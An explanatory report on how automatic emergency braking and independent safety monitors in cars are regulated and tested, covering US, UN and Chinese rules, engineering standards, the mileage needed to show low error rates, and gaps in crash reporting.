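Toyota and Volkswagen had also proposed allowing contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA calculated that this would cause one more death, three more serious injuries and about 2,200 more minor injuries among pedestrians each year.

The carmakers were right that, with the same sensors, earlier braking means more false alarms. But better sensors can offset this, and NHTSA had tested a car priced below the market average that could meet the requirements, though not in every run. Neither side knew the size of the effect.

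Whether the rule prevents more injuries than it causes could depend on how often it leads to false braking and how often false braking injures someone. Nobody has measured either rate. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so if the rule eventually caused one extra false braking per 100,000 miles, there would be 30 million a year. If one in 1,000 of them injured someone, the 30,000 injuries would outnumber those prevented. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be 300 injuries.

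### The delay proposed in November 2026

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the new administration's request. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. Some news reports treated the delay as settled, and NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, gives the same impression.

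NHTSA's administrator said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that it still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had been more optimistic, citing tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In those tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 43 mph in every run rose from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. Both findings may be right, since the US standard also tests at higher speeds and in the dark.

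*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and especially confusing because the government is also trying to speed up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. NHTSA is now asking the public for the data on false braking that neither it nor the carmakers had in 2024.

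### Brakes without a pedal

Another NHTSA proposal, from June 2026, concerns only the brakes and would not test safety monitors. FMVSS 135 requires a foot pedal for the brakes, which serves no purpose in a car without driving controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that such cars could omit the pedal if an onboard system controls the brakes. A system that could only send braking commands from outside the car would not qualify.

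The required stopping distances would stay the same, for example 70 metres from 62 mph. In a car without a brake pedal, NHTSA would measure the distance from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command, so the time the system takes to detect a hazard and decide to brake would not count. A car with Uber's one-second delay could pass, because the delay came before the command.

### UN and Chinese rules

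In Europe, Japan and many other places, carmakers follow UN regulations, and an authority approves each model before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars. UN Regulation 152 covers AEB in cars and vans. A car must avoid hitting a stationary car at up to about 25 mph. At higher speeds it only has to slow down enough before the impact, so a car travelling at 37 mph may still hit the stationary car at 22 mph.

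This lets the AEB decide later. With the brakes from the earlier examples, the AEB in a car travelling at 37 mph has to decide 1.5 seconds ahead to stop in time, but only 1.1 seconds ahead to cut the impact speed to 22 mph. At ten frames a second, that gives it four more frames to check whether the hazard is real. Regulation 152 also allows failures in up to 10 per cent of test runs with cars and pedestrians, so manufacturers need a smaller margin. The drawback is that the car will have a serious collision in some cases where a US-compliant car would stop.

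| Rule | Missed hazards | False reactions | Independent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FMVSS 127 | No contact in tests at up to 62 mph | Less than 0.25 g of added braking in two scenes | AEB must detect its own malfunctions, but needs no separate channel |
| UN Regulation 152 | No contact at low speed, limited impact speed above that | Manufacturer must show that the design avoids braking without an imminent collision | Warning of failures, but no separate channel |
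| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Part of the same safety argument, with no fixed limit per mile | Outside audit and monitoring in service, but no prescribed second channel |
| China's AEB standard, GB 39901 | Track tests with vehicles and vulnerable road users | Tests for wrong reactions | No prescribed second channel |

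The UN regulation on automated driving systems requires the manufacturer to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Authorities check it with audits and with tests on tracks and roads. A short list of tests wouldn't be enough, because a robotaxi has to handle far more situations than an AEB system. A safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes, but two manufacturers could weigh false braking quite differently and both gain approval.

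China is making its AEB standard mandatory from 2028. The earlier voluntary version tested for false reactions to cars in neighbouring lanes and to an iron plate in the road, much like the two US scenes. China's draft safety standard for automated driving systems takes a similar approach to the UN's, with a safety case and tests.

### What engineering standards ask of a monitor

Developers also use industry standards for designing and justifying a system. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people could still control it. A higher rating means stricter requirements.

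In driver assistance, this method tends to make false braking the more serious fault. If an AEB system fails to brake, the driver still can, but if it brakes fully on a highway for no reason, nobody may be able to prevent a crash. That judgement doesn't apply to a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a hazard.

ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two components with lower ratings. They must show that the components are sufficiently independent, which means looking for common causes of failure such as a shared power supply. A doer/checker design can use this rule to assign most of the safety requirement to the simple checker.

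ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Uber's software was working as programmed when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so that error falls under this standard. Tesla's false braking in 2021 falls under ISO 26262 because it followed a break in communication between two chips. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions, such as low sun, that trigger missed hazards or false alarms. They reduce the risk from known conditions and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

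UL 4600 was written for vehicles without a human driver and, like the UN regulation, requires a safety case. A developer who relies on a monitor has to justify the claims that it will catch the main software's errors and that the two won't fail together. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for missed hazards or false alarms, but it calls for developers to attach measurable indicators to their claims and to keep checking them after the vehicle is on the road.

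Some of the most important indicators cannot be measured directly. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car approaching a crosswalk. Engineers want to know the probability that the car overlooks a pedestrian, but it has no record of the people it overlooks. Schubert and colleagues suggest indirect measures, such as disagreement among several versions of the perception network, or the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. These measures can also mislead. For example, if every version of the network learned from the same images, all of them may miss the same truck and so show no disagreement.

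### What AEB has prevented on real roads

Studies of real crashes show a large benefit from AEB. AAA (2024), the American motoring association, cites NHTSA studies that found up to 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. A partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA estimated in 2025 that AEB reduced these crashes by 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models and by 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no reduction on unlit roads at night. In 2025 the partnership estimated a 9 per cent reduction for a broader group that also included cyclist crashes.

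These studies mostly count how often the equipped car hits something in front of it. They don't show how often it brakes needlessly or how often another car then hits it from behind. There seems to be no public figure for false AEB activations per mile across the US fleet. Tesla's recorded incidents came to about one per 1.1 million miles, but they involved cruise control rather than AEB, and the count was probably incomplete.

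Comparing cars with and without AEB will also be harder in future studies. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a monitor has driven *n* miles without a single false braking. That doesn't mean its rate is zero, because it may have been lucky. If false brakings occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is $e^{-rn}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

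$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to missed hazards, but the rates that matter are much lower:

| Claim | Miles needed without an event | Time for 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 false braking per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 30 days |
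| Fewer than 1 fatal miss per 100 million miles | 300 million | 82 years |

With one false braking, the developer needs about 474,000 miles instead of 300,000 to support the same claim. Strictly, the count also starts again with each software update, since a new version may behave differently. In a similar calculation in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

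A separate monitor's misses are even harder to count, because the monitor is needed only when the main driving software fails. If that happens once in a million miles, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300,000 miles will contain no such failure. Those miles would then provide plenty of data on the monitor's false alarms but none on whether it can prevent a crash.

This leads engineers to focus on the error they can see. Suppose they try the invented fleet's sensitive and reluctant settings for 100,000 miles each. With the reluctant setting, false brakings fall from about ten to about one, which passengers and managers will notice. Expected missed emergencies rise tenfold, but only from 0.01 to 0.1, so there is a 90 per cent chance that the reluctant setting misses nothing during the trial. If so, it will look like the better setting, even to engineers who don't value comfort above lives.

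A fatal crash can create the opposite pressure, and a company might then make its monitor too sensitive. It would again lack the data to know that it had.

### Ways to get evidence sooner

Engineers can replay recorded drives through a new version of the monitor to count false alarms quickly after every update. At 30 mph, 300,000 miles of recordings last 10,000 hours, and a thousand computers can replay them in ten hours. But the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the monitor. Once the monitor would have braked, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, such as whether the car behind would have stopped. Engineers who repeatedly adjust the monitor to the same recordings may also fix only the false alarms in those recordings.

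A developer can test a monitor on new roads by running it silently, recording its decisions while it is disconnected from the brakes. If it raises an alarm and the car drives on safely, the alarm was probably false. If the driver brakes hard and the monitor raised no alarm, it may have missed a hazard. Many cases remain unclear, because a driver who brakes just after an alarm may have prevented a crash or may only have been cautious. Silent running also can't measure the harm from false braking, because the monitor never applies the brakes, and it takes many miles to encounter rare hazards.

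In an afternoon, a simulator can run a thousand scenarios in which a child enters the road, with the surrounding traffic reacting when the car brakes. It is better suited to finding missed hazards than to counting false alarms. A simulated car brakes for spray or a steel plate only if someone has modelled how those appear to its sensors, and the strange objects that cause false alarms on real roads are the ones nobody thought to include. Simulation can also underestimate misses, because simulated sensors often work better than real ones, as in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash.

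The last method, *fault injection*, means causing failures on purpose, so engineers don't have to wait for the main software to fail. They might blind a camera, delay its data or delete a pedestrian from the object list, and then check whether the monitor still brakes. By the same 3/*n* rule, 300 injected faults without a miss show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 such faults.

Engineers can combine that result with road data. Suppose 3 million miles without a dangerous failure show that the main software fails less than once in a million miles. If the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those failures, both fail together less than once in 100 million miles. The developer has then supported the claim with 3 million miles and 300 tests instead of 300 million miles. (The confidence is somewhat lower, at least 90 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.)

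This saving is one of the best arguments for a separate monitor, but it depends on the injected faults being as hard for the monitor to catch as real ones. A monitor with its own lidar can easily detect a deleted pedestrian on a clear day. If in practice the main software misses pedestrians in dense fog, the monitor may miss them too, and the true rate could be many times higher. The developer would also have to choose new faults and repeat the tests after each update, because the failures that remain in better software can be harder for the monitor to catch, as they were in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation.

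### What crash reports leave out

Once vehicles are in service, regulators could learn about both errors from companies' records. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The window matters for counting missed hazards because a driver may take over just before impact. Tesla uses a window of only five seconds in its own safety statistics, according to a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

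The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so its data can't provide crash rates. The senators also list events the order leaves out because no crash occurs, including near misses with children and sudden unplanned stops.

Spurious braking is therefore mostly absent from these reports. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver behind stops in time, there is nothing to report. The same is true of a missed hazard if the pedestrian jumps clear. But dangerous misses are more likely to end in a crash, so the reports include a larger share of them than of false alarms.

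NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects and says it isn't meant for comparing companies. The order works reasonably well as a warning, since one unusual crash can be enough to start an investigation. The senators also want NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size and reports of sudden stops. Those reports would have to give the cause of each stop. Companies would have a reason to classify doubtful stops as justified, so NHTSA would have to check a sample of the recordings itself.
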